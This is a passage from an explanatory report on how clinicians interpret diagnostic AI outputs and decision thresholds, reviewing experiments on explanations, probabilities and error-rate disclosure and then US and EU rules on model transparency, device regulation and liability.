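An experiment on disclosure could test whether doctors who know the operating point end up closer to 35% or 64% than doctors who don't. Existing experiments tested other information, but some measured how people revise an estimate after seeing an AI result.

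### Explanations of single outputs

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who took an online survey. Each read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

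Participants judged two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three came with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half the participants also saw a heatmap of the X-ray areas the model had relied on.

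| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The result is compatible with no benefit, but also with heatmaps recovering more than half of the accuracy lost. Jabbour and colleagues had made the fault easy to see. The heatmap for the age-biased model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The Hospitalist reports that without explanations, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have (lower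 specificity).

A model that gives everyone over 80 a high score is badly calibrated for that age group. A calibration plot for patients over 80 would show this directly. A clinician using a heatmap instead has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, work out what the case has in common with others, and then discount the prediction by some unknown amount. In the experiment, clinicians rarely managed this within a few cases. None of them were told how the model performed by age group, so the experiment can't show whether that would have worked better.

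Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

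Explanations in words seem to be more persuasive. For *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT that was right about 73% of the time, and then divided the points again. They earned more for placing points on the correct diagnosis. Khanna and colleagues randomly assigned students to see a single diagnosis or a set of probabilities, with or without the clinical reasoning behind it.

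| Average probability given to the correct diagnosis | Single diagnosis | Single diagnosis, explained | Probabilities | Probabilities, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice was correct | 89.0% | 95.6% | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| When the advice was wrong | 10.4% | 7.3% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Explanations made students follow the advice more closely whether it was right or wrong. With both formats combined, they raised accuracy by about six points when the advice was correct and lowered it by nearly five when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues give slightly different figures in different parts of the paper, with gains of 4.3 to 6.3 points and losses of 4.4 to 4.9. Because most of the advice was correct, the explanations raised accuracy by about three points overall, but they would have lowered it if the system had been wrong often enough.

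Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had been right at first. They initially gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 79.9%. After the advice, they gave it 35.7% if there was no explanation and 21.3% if there was one. Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' final answers. For cases where the advice was wrong, the required accuracy was 76% without explanations and 79% with them, while the AI's actual accuracy was 73%. Explanations made students rely on the advice more, but did not help them recognise when it was right.

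These were students, and experienced doctors may be harder to persuade. Still, an explanation supports a conclusion the system has already reached, and a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis can look much like one for the right diagnosis. An operating point differs because it also describes how often the system is wrong. The results for explanations therefore don't show whether disclosing a threshold would work.

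### Showing a probability instead of a flag

Doctors don't need to know the threshold if a product shows a probability. In the student experiment, seeing probabilities made people more cautious about relying on the AI. When the advice came without explanations, students who saw probabilities did 7.8 points better than those who saw a single diagnosis if the advice was wrong, and 3.3 points worse if it was right. The AI was right 73% of the time, so these effects almost cancelled out and the students' average accuracy hardly changed.

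In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing an AI's probabilities to practising radiologists. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same cases both with and without AI, usually at least two weeks apart. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

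The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the participants. When radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's probabilities made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that the patient was healthy.

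Agarwal and colleagues compared these revisions with Bayes' rule, using a formula with two weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(doctor's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's output is for a patient with the abnormality than for one without it. A doctor who reasons correctly gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own (d = 1), and allows for any overlap between them. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 (standard error 0.02) and d was 0.88 (standard error 0.01), so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own opinion nearly full weight.

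The radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose an abnormality affects 15% of patients and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. Taken alone, that output is evidence of the abnormality. But if the radiologist has already seen the faint shadow that produced it and judged it harmless, the output adds no new information. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have lowered them. Underweighting the AI would only have reduced its benefit. Agarwal and colleagues show that double-counting the evidence is needed to explain why some AI results made the radiologists' assessments worse.

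The table applies these weights to the patient with a 10% risk to suggest what might happen if clinicians learned a system's operating point. This is an extrapolation, because the radiologists saw probabilities rather than flags, and their individual weights varied widely.

| | Threshold A: correct risk | Threshold B: correct risk | Threshold A: with the radiologists' weights | Threshold B: with the radiologists' weights |
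|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 64% | 18% | 23% |
| Not flagged | 0.7% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 8.8% |

A doctor who knew the operating point but updated like the average radiologist would react to a flag almost the same way under either threshold. The difference between the two settings would shrink from 29 percentage points to 5. She would also remain far too worried about unflagged patients. To benefit fully from knowing the threshold, she would need practice using it, or software that did the calculation for her. Even the software might not be enough, since the radiologists in the experiment already had a probability on the screen and gave it too little weight.

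General information about the AI wasn't enough either. Before starting, every participant received performance figures for the system, a comparison with other radiologists, and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Only 16% later said they considered the AI inaccurate. Because everyone received this training, the experiment can't show how much it helped, but participants clearly still didn't update correctly.

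*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which people underweighted AI advice. The Chinese students instead trusted the AI too much. The difference could be due to their inexperience or to the type of advice, since a named diagnosis is easier to adopt than a probability. If some clinicians trust a system too little and others too much, telling everyone its error rates could lead the first group to rely on it more and the second to rely on it less. A trial that reported only average reliance might then miss an improvement.

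Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the two sources properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. That would avoid the updating errors. But nobody would check individual results in the automated cases, so much would depend on whoever set the cut-offs for automation.

### Accuracy scores that hide a defect

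Developers often publish an accuracy figure from their own tests, but that figure may not hold at a new site. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, created a similar situation for 330 members of the public. In 30 rounds, participants had to judge whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, while bad ones, which the researchers call "lemons", were right only 15% of the time.

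With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw a test accuracy for each system, but a third of the lemons scored as high as a good system. With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed the remaining lemons. The second column of the table follows from the experiment's design. The third shows participants' earnings converted into extra correct decisions.

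| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score gives the right answer | Extra correct decisions out of ten with partial disclosure (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 1.2 (0.24) |
| 6 | 65% | 0.8 (0.19) |
| 9 | 34% | 0.3 (0.23) |

Partial disclosure did not noticeably change how often participants delegated, but it improved accuracy because they chose better systems when they delegated. The benefit shrank as lemons became more common, and with nine lemons it could have been due to chance. A high test score is useful only if most systems with high scores also work in practice. When products were tested at new hospitals, some worked well at their default thresholds and others worked badly, which suggests that purchasers can't assume that most high-scoring systems will work in practice.

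Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only with nine lemons, where it led to three more correct decisions out of ten. Participants could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They lost about five correct answers out of 30 by relying on themselves too often. The radiologists had also favoured their own judgement over more accurate advice.

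Participants also learned little from experience. Their estimates of the number of lemons did not improve much, even though they found out after every round whether the decision had been correct, feedback that clinicians seldom get. This is evidence against the idea that users will discover a system's quality for themselves, though 30 rounds is a short time.

The experiment is a better guide to purchasing than to diagnosis. Participants were not clinicians, and only one of the three tasks was medical. They chose among systems and delegated whole decisions, whereas a radiologist usually has one system and reads the image herself. A system that is right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is also unlike most faulty products, because a user could do well by always choosing the opposite answer. The effect sizes are therefore unlikely to carry over to hospitals. The finding that a partial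 quality measure can mislead when hidden defects are common depends less on these details, since it follows from the arithmetic.

### Error rates and blame

Knowing how often a system is wrong can also affect how people judge a doctor after a mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. The jurors read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the two groups had 652 and 682 people, and each group was randomly divided among five versions of the case.

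Two versions included an error rate. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that have the disease, and the false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that don't. Brown University gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its false omission rate is 1% | About 33% |
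| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Each version had about 130 jurors, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the other differences are too large for that. In the fifth version, the AI found the abnormality, but jurors learned that half of its flags were false alarms. Bernstein says that telling jurors the error rates reduced the radiologist's perceived liability, and suggests that many people otherwise think of AI as "magic".

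Disclosing the error rate makes the AI look less reliable, which explains why jurors might forgive a radiologist for rejecting a flag. This explanation fits less well when the AI agreed with the radiologist, because a false omission rate of 1% makes the AI look very reliable. Jurors may have reasoned that if such a good system also missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see, and so found the radiologist's mistake more understandable.

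Both error rates depend on the threshold, so a developer who changes the threshold also changes the error rates a jury might hear, and perhaps how much the jury blames the doctor. Jurors may even learn an error rate in court that the doctor didn't know when she made the diagnosis.

The experiment measured opinions about blame, so it provides no evidence that disclosure improves diagnosis. Avoiding blame could conflict with diagnosing well. Under threshold A, a radiologist who rejects a doubtful flag will usually be right, but she knows that a jury may punish her if she is wrong. If she responds by accepting more flags, she will order more unnecessary tests. The participants also read short vignettes alone, whereas jurors at a trial hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can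 Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some countries court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine liability. How the law assigns responsibility is a separate question.

A later experiment, with nearly 300 mock jurors according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, suggests that the order of reading matters too. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein explains that jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once alone and then again with AI. Reading a scan twice takes longer, but it lets a doctor form the independent estimate that the Bayesian calculation requires.

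### Longer use and rarer disease

All of these experiments were short. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw six cases with AI, and the Chinese students saw 15. People who use a system for years may behave differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI product for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year.

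An experiment lasting an afternoon would have captured only the initial scepticism. It is less clear whether the change was an improvement. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. The study was observational, and agreement between a radiologist and the AI doesn't prove that either was correct. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results, while others rejected almost none. They can't all have been responding correctly to the same operating point unless their patients differed just as much.

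Disease also tends to be far more common in experiments than in ordinary practice. Every patient in the study by Jabbour and colleagues was in hospital with respiratory failure, and half of the cases in Erlei and colleagues' tasks were positive. The higher prevalence affects how important the threshold appears. The table shows the correct risk after each result for three starting levels of risk.

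| Risk before the result | Flagged, A | Flagged, B | Not flagged, A | Not flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 35% | 64% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 83% | 94% | 6% | 17% |

At a starting risk of 50%, a flag means disease is very likely under either threshold, and most doctors would act on it. At 1% or 10%, whether they should act could well depend on the threshold. An experiment with many sick patients would therefore underestimate how much doctors gain from knowing the threshold when the system flags someone. It would overestimate how much they gain when the system doesn't flag someone, because the patient's remaining risk is 6% or 17%, depending on the threshold, in such an experiment but well below 1% in a screening programme.

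### The experiment on thresholds

Two other studies deal more closely with the threshold, but neither tests whether clinicians benefit from knowing it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, one group of participants saw performance indicators for the algorithm. The researchers fixed these at values good enough for clinical use, and all the advice was correct, so they could not test whether the indicators helped anyone reject bad advice or whether people would have reacted differently to worse figures.

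*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* does vary the threshold, but in a statistical model. It estimates how many cancers would be among the mammograms that an AI removes from radiologists' reading lists at different thresholds. The result depends partly on how well radiologists read the mammograms that are left, so the analysis assumes in turn that they find an additional 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the cancers there. The width of that range shows how much the result depends on human behaviour. In the AJMC interview, Bernstein describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off that each practice has to consider for itself.

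To test the effect of disclosure directly, researchers could run one model at thresholds A and B, keeping every patient's score the same, and randomly assign doctors to one of them. Half of the doctors at each threshold would see only the flag, and the other half would also see the sensitivity and specificity. All of them would estimate the patient's risk before and after seeing the result. For a patient who starts at 10%, doctors who see the sensitivity and specificity and reason correctly should give estimates after a flag that differ by 29 percentage points between the two thresholds. Doctors who see only the flag should give about the same estimate at both.

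If doctors updated like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the difference would be only 5 points. Assuming estimates vary as much as they did there, researchers would need roughly 500 independent estimates at each threshold for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 15 for a difference of 29 points. A small trial could therefore find no effect even if disclosure helped a little. The trial should also include unflagged patients who have the disease, because doctors learn least from everyday experience about the cases a system misses.

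## What the law makes developers disclose

Nobody has yet tested in an experiment whether doctors diagnose better when they know a system's operating point. Without that evidence, US regulators required makers of health-record software, from January 2025, to give hospitals 31 facts about each prediction tool they supplied. They repealed the requirement in October 2026, with effect from 28 December. The rule is a rough natural experiment in compulsory disclosure, though how much we can learn from it about thresholds depends on which facts were on the list.

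### Thirty-one facts about each tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a rule known as HTI-1, added conditions for prediction tools such as sepsis alerts. Developers had to let users see how they had designed, trained and tested each tool. They also had to manage its risks and publish a summary of how they did so.

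ONC called the required facts "source attributes", and many people called the resulting disclosure a model card. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the attributes, starting with the developer's name and the source of funding. The regulation divides the 31 attributes into nine groups.

| Group | Number of attributes | Closest item to the calibration stage |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | What the output value is, and whether it is a prediction, a classification or a recommendation |
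| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data included, and how relevant they are to the intended setting |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, and where |
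| Performance | 5 | "Validity" and fairness in the developer's own data and in outside data |
| Maintenance | 4 | Validity and fairness in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool |

The 31 attributes don't include the decision threshold, the reason for it or a calibration plot. The performance group comes closest, but the regulation doesn't say how to measure validity, so a developer could report an AUC and leave out sensitivity and specificity. The developers of the diabetes system DIASENTINEL could have filled in every attribute without mentioning that their high-risk tier starts at 5.6%.

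If developers had no information on external validation or on performance in local data, they only had to say so. They had to supply the attributes only for their own tools. For tools from another company or from the hospital itself, the software had to provide fields for the information, but the developer didn't have to fill them in.

A conscientious developer might still have disclosed the threshold under "details and output" or "known risks". The rule also required developers to analyse risks to validity, fairness and safety, and a badly chosen threshold is a risk to all three. But no provision specifically entitled a hospital to see the threshold.

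### Why the agency withdrew the requirement

The agency, then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed the repeal on 29 December 2025 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). It cited a presidential order to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy, although it noted that it had first proposed the transparency requirements more than six months before that policy existed. It also gave four practical reasons for the repeal.

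Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients. The agency added that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one. It also had no public evidence that the rule had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on local data.

Its second reason was that the expected savings had not appeared. In 2024 the agency had predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and estimated that better sepsis detection alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now said it had found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.

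The third reason was that the rule applied to certified record software but not to similar AI sold by other companies, which developers called "simply unacceptable". This unequal treatment is an argument for extending the rule at least as much as for repealing it, but the agency said it lacked the legal power to treat similar technologies alike. Finally, developers had told the agency that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation.

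Much of this evidence came from the companies that had to comply. ASTP/ONC cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents developers of record software, for both the clinicians' lack of time and the unequal treatment. The association sent the letter less than four months after the requirement took effect. It later welcomed the final rule, saying it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026).

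The association's account of clinicians is still plausible. Most of the health professionals whom Aranovich and Matulionyte interviewed in Australia and New Zealand also wanted little technical detail. The missing savings are weaker evidence, because the agency judged a ten-year forecast after less than one year. Hospitals may take longer than that to replace a prediction tool, and many kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

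The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is known as HTI-5. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for keeping to the proposal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the repeal also ends the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

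### The readers whom nobody counted

A large majority of commenters opposed the proposed repeal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff responsible for governance, purchasing and safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside. A hospital's AI committee could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's statements with the tool's performance.

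ONC's earlier guidance supports this objection. In an explainer, ONC (2024) told developers that a hospital could restrict the attributes to a group of users. ONC's *decision support interventions*, guidance on the same rule, also says that the software need not offer these functions to everyone. If a hospital gave access only to its AI committee, bedside clinicians could not have opened the cards, even if the committee found them useful. So the share of clinicians who opened the cards is a poor measure of how useful the cards are.

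The objection also fits the distinction between judging one output and judging the setting. A committee choosing between products needs to know the training population and the results of outside tests, and the 31 attributes covered both. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a flag needs to know the operating point, which the attributes didn't necessarily include. Clinicians may have ignored the cards partly because the cards lacked figures they could use.

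The commenters explained how committees could have used the cards, but they didn't show that any committee did. ASTP/ONC said it had no evidence of use, including by administrators. A few hospitals could have settled the question by counting how often their staff opened the pages, or by describing a purchase that the cards changed.

### What the experiment can still show

A natural experiment needs a measured outcome and a comparison. Neither the agency nor its critics seem to have measured the outcome for HTI-1, but researchers could still collect some of the evidence.

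Lu and colleagues audited Epic's model briefs well before the rule and found no calibration plots. Researchers could start by repeating that audit on the pages that hospitals could see in 2026, which would show whether compulsory disclosure added anything about calibration. Tools from outside companies would make a useful comparison, because they appear in the same record software but their developers had no duty to supply the attributes. If documentation improved equally for both kinds of tool, the rule probably wasn't the cause.

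The repeal offers a second test. HTI-5 still allows developers to publish the attributes, so from 28 December each company can keep its pages up to date, let them go out of date or remove them. If most developers keep them up to date, either the work was cheap or their customers wanted the information. If most remove them and hospitals don't complain, that would support the agency's position. Researchers would need to save copies of the pages before the repeal takes effect.

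Neither test would show whether disclosing thresholds helps anyone, because HTI-1 never required developers to disclose them. The repeal therefore doesn't show that doctors have no use for an operating point, since the card may not have contained one.

Governments can also require companies to keep records of what their software does. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public knows this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. The software isn't diagnostic, and the figures don't show how many of the AI's approvals were mistaken. Still, the figures describe the AI's errors in use,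 which a document written before installation can't do.

### Software that a doctor can check

ONC left the safety of algorithms partly to the FDA, but the FDA doesn't regulate every tool that supports a diagnosis. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some decision software from the law on medical devices. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
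2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the developer doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes most of the products in the tests at new hospitals. Mia, CAD4TB and Diagnocat all analyse images, so they would count as devices in the US no matter how much they showed the doctor. Congress in effect left the FDA to assess their performance. A tool that works only from the patient's record could qualify for the exemption, and for such a tool the fourth condition is close to a legal definition of expert oversight.

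The Act doesn't specify what the "basis" of a recommendation includes. The FDA advises developers to describe the tool's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of validation studies. A threshold arguably belongs on that list too, because a doctor who doesn't know it can review only part of the basis of the recommendation. The Cleveland Clinic's blood-clot calculator, for example, labelled patients "high-risk" at a predicted risk of 0.75% or more. A doctor could check every input and agree that a patient's risk was 0.8%, but without the cut-off she wouldn't know why the patient was labelled "high-risk".

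The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had previously considered software a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers can now offer more tools without FDA review, so it matters more that doctors can check them. The FDA still treats urgent decisions differently, because a doctor who must act within minutes may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

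The exemption and HTI-5 together leave a gap in oversight. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's device review. Until now, HTI-1 at least required developers to describe these tools. After 28 December, the fourth condition will still require the software to be open to review, but no agency will routinely check this before sale. A developer that judges its own tool exempt doesn't have to ask the FDA to confirm the exemption.

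### What the FDA recommends for devices

Manufacturers of AI devices must give the FDA much more information than they give the public. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what to include in an application, with sections on labelling, model development, validation, monitoring after sale, and the public summary.

In its section on model development, the draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they determined any thresholds and calibrated the model's output, where these steps apply. This covers both probability calibration and threshold setting, which no line of HTI-1 did. But manufacturers give the explanation to the FDA's reviewers in their application, and much of an application remains confidential.

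For users and the public, the draft offers an example of a model card and a sample public summary that contains one. Manufacturers don't have to adopt either. The draft is marked as not for implementation, and even a final version would only make recommendations. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means something is suggested but not required, and that manufacturers can take another approach if they satisfy the underlying law.

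Most of the public summaries that auditors have examined lack an operating point. More could include one if manufacturers widely adopted the sample summary. But hospitals would learn more about why a threshold was chosen only if manufacturers copied the reasons from the application into the card.

### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include any AI medical device that an independent body must assess before sale, a category that covers most diagnostic software. Three articles of the Act are directly relevant to clinicians.

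Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for the institution deploying it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Under Article 26, the institution must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

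None of the three articles mentions a decision threshold, but there is a good argument that a provider can't comply without disclosing the operating point. Article 14 requires that a doctor be able to interpret the system's output correctly. The absence of a flag is much more reassuring under threshold A than under threshold B, so a doctor who doesn't know which applies can't do that. A provider could reply that its instructions give an AUC, which is a metric of accuracy, and that the doctor remains free to disregard any result. The wording allows both readings, and no court can decide between them until the articles apply.

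These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted, they would apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it also proposed changing the Act so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. In December 2026, a European hospital therefore can't rely on Article 13 to obtain a threshold from the maker of a diagnostic device. Existing device law requires the instructions for use to state the device's performance characteristics but, like Article 13, doesn't mention thresholds.

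The AI Act also affects who may change a setting. A hospital takes on the provider's legal duties if it makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Kheiron had to give Mia new thresholds for Aberdeen, and a hospital that made such a change on its own might be unsure whether it counted as a substantial modification. A provider can remove this doubt by including a range of permitted thresholds in the original assessment.

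The reason for a threshold reaches different people under the American and European rules.

| Rule | Who learns the performance results | Who learns the reason for the threshold | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 | The hospital, in whatever measure the developer chooses | Nobody, unless the developer volunteers it | Binding until 28 December |
| FDA draft of 2025 | The FDA, and the public through the summary | The FDA | Recommendations only |
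| AI Act | The hospital, through the instructions | Authorities and assessors, through the technical file | Not yet binding on makers of medical devices |

The AI Act requires developers to explain their main design choices, and what the system is designed to optimise, in a technical file. They must show this file to the authorities and to the body that assesses the device, but need not show it to customers. This protects trade secrets, and a regulator is better placed than a ward doctor to check a statistical method. But the regulator generally doesn't know the local conditions that help determine whether a threshold is right, so it can judge only part of the explanation.

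### Unequal errors

American hospitals also have a duty that indirectly involves thresholds. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bars health care organisations that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include diagnostic AI. Since May 2025, these organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

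The duty to investigate depends on whether a tool uses certain inputs, but a threshold can treat groups unequally even if the tool uses none of them. Suppose a hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. If the predictions are accurate for one group but half the real risk for another, people in the second group get a flag only when their real risk reaches 20%. By the formula that links thresholds to harms, the hospital treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm in the first group, but four times as bad in the second. Nobody chose that difference, and a list of the model's inputs would not reveal it. The general ban on discrimination could still apply, but the hospital would need a calibration plot for each group to notice the problem.

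Under HTI-1, developers had to report how they assessed fairness, including any results in outside data. After the repeal, developers no longer have to provide this information, although the hospital keeps its duty. The health department's civil rights office has said that when it investigates a complaint, it may consider whether the developer told the hospital about potential discrimination and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. A hospital that received no information may therefore have a partial excuse, but a weaker one if it never asked for any.

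### Liability for a setting that the doctor couldn't see

If a system misses a cancer because of its threshold, the patient may sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer. The outcome will depend on the country and the facts, and few courts have decided such cases. General legal principles still give some indication of what happens when the doctor could not have known the threshold.

A malpractice claim in the US usually depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same circumstances. It is hard to call a doctor negligent for not knowing a threshold that the developer never disclosed. But if a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, the absence of a flag is a poor defence, particularly if the product's label warns users not to rely on it. An experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that the error rates a jury hears may also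 affect its verdict.

The hospital's position is different because it bought and configured the system. Courts in many US states hold hospitals directly responsible for providing and maintaining safe equipment. If a hospital could have checked the flag rate after a software update but didn't, or raised a threshold to reduce its workload without looking at missed cases, a court can examine that decision. A hospital whose product shows only findings and has no adjustable threshold, like some of those in Ankara, has a better defence.

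Developers face claims over defective products and inadequate warnings. Under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer of drugs or devices can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. A developer that relies on this defence has to show that its warning was adequate. If the instructions never said that the default setting misses one cancer in five, the patient's lawyer can argue that it wasn't. Disclosing the operating point may therefore protect the developer as well as inform the doctor.

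A developer's exposure to state-law claims also depends on how its device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway, which include nearly all AI devices, generally lack this protection, as the court had decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). For tools that aren't devices, it is also uncertain whether a court will treat software as a product.

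European law will soon make it easier for patients to obtain the evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring into national law a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The evidence could include the threshold, the reason for it and the results at other settings.

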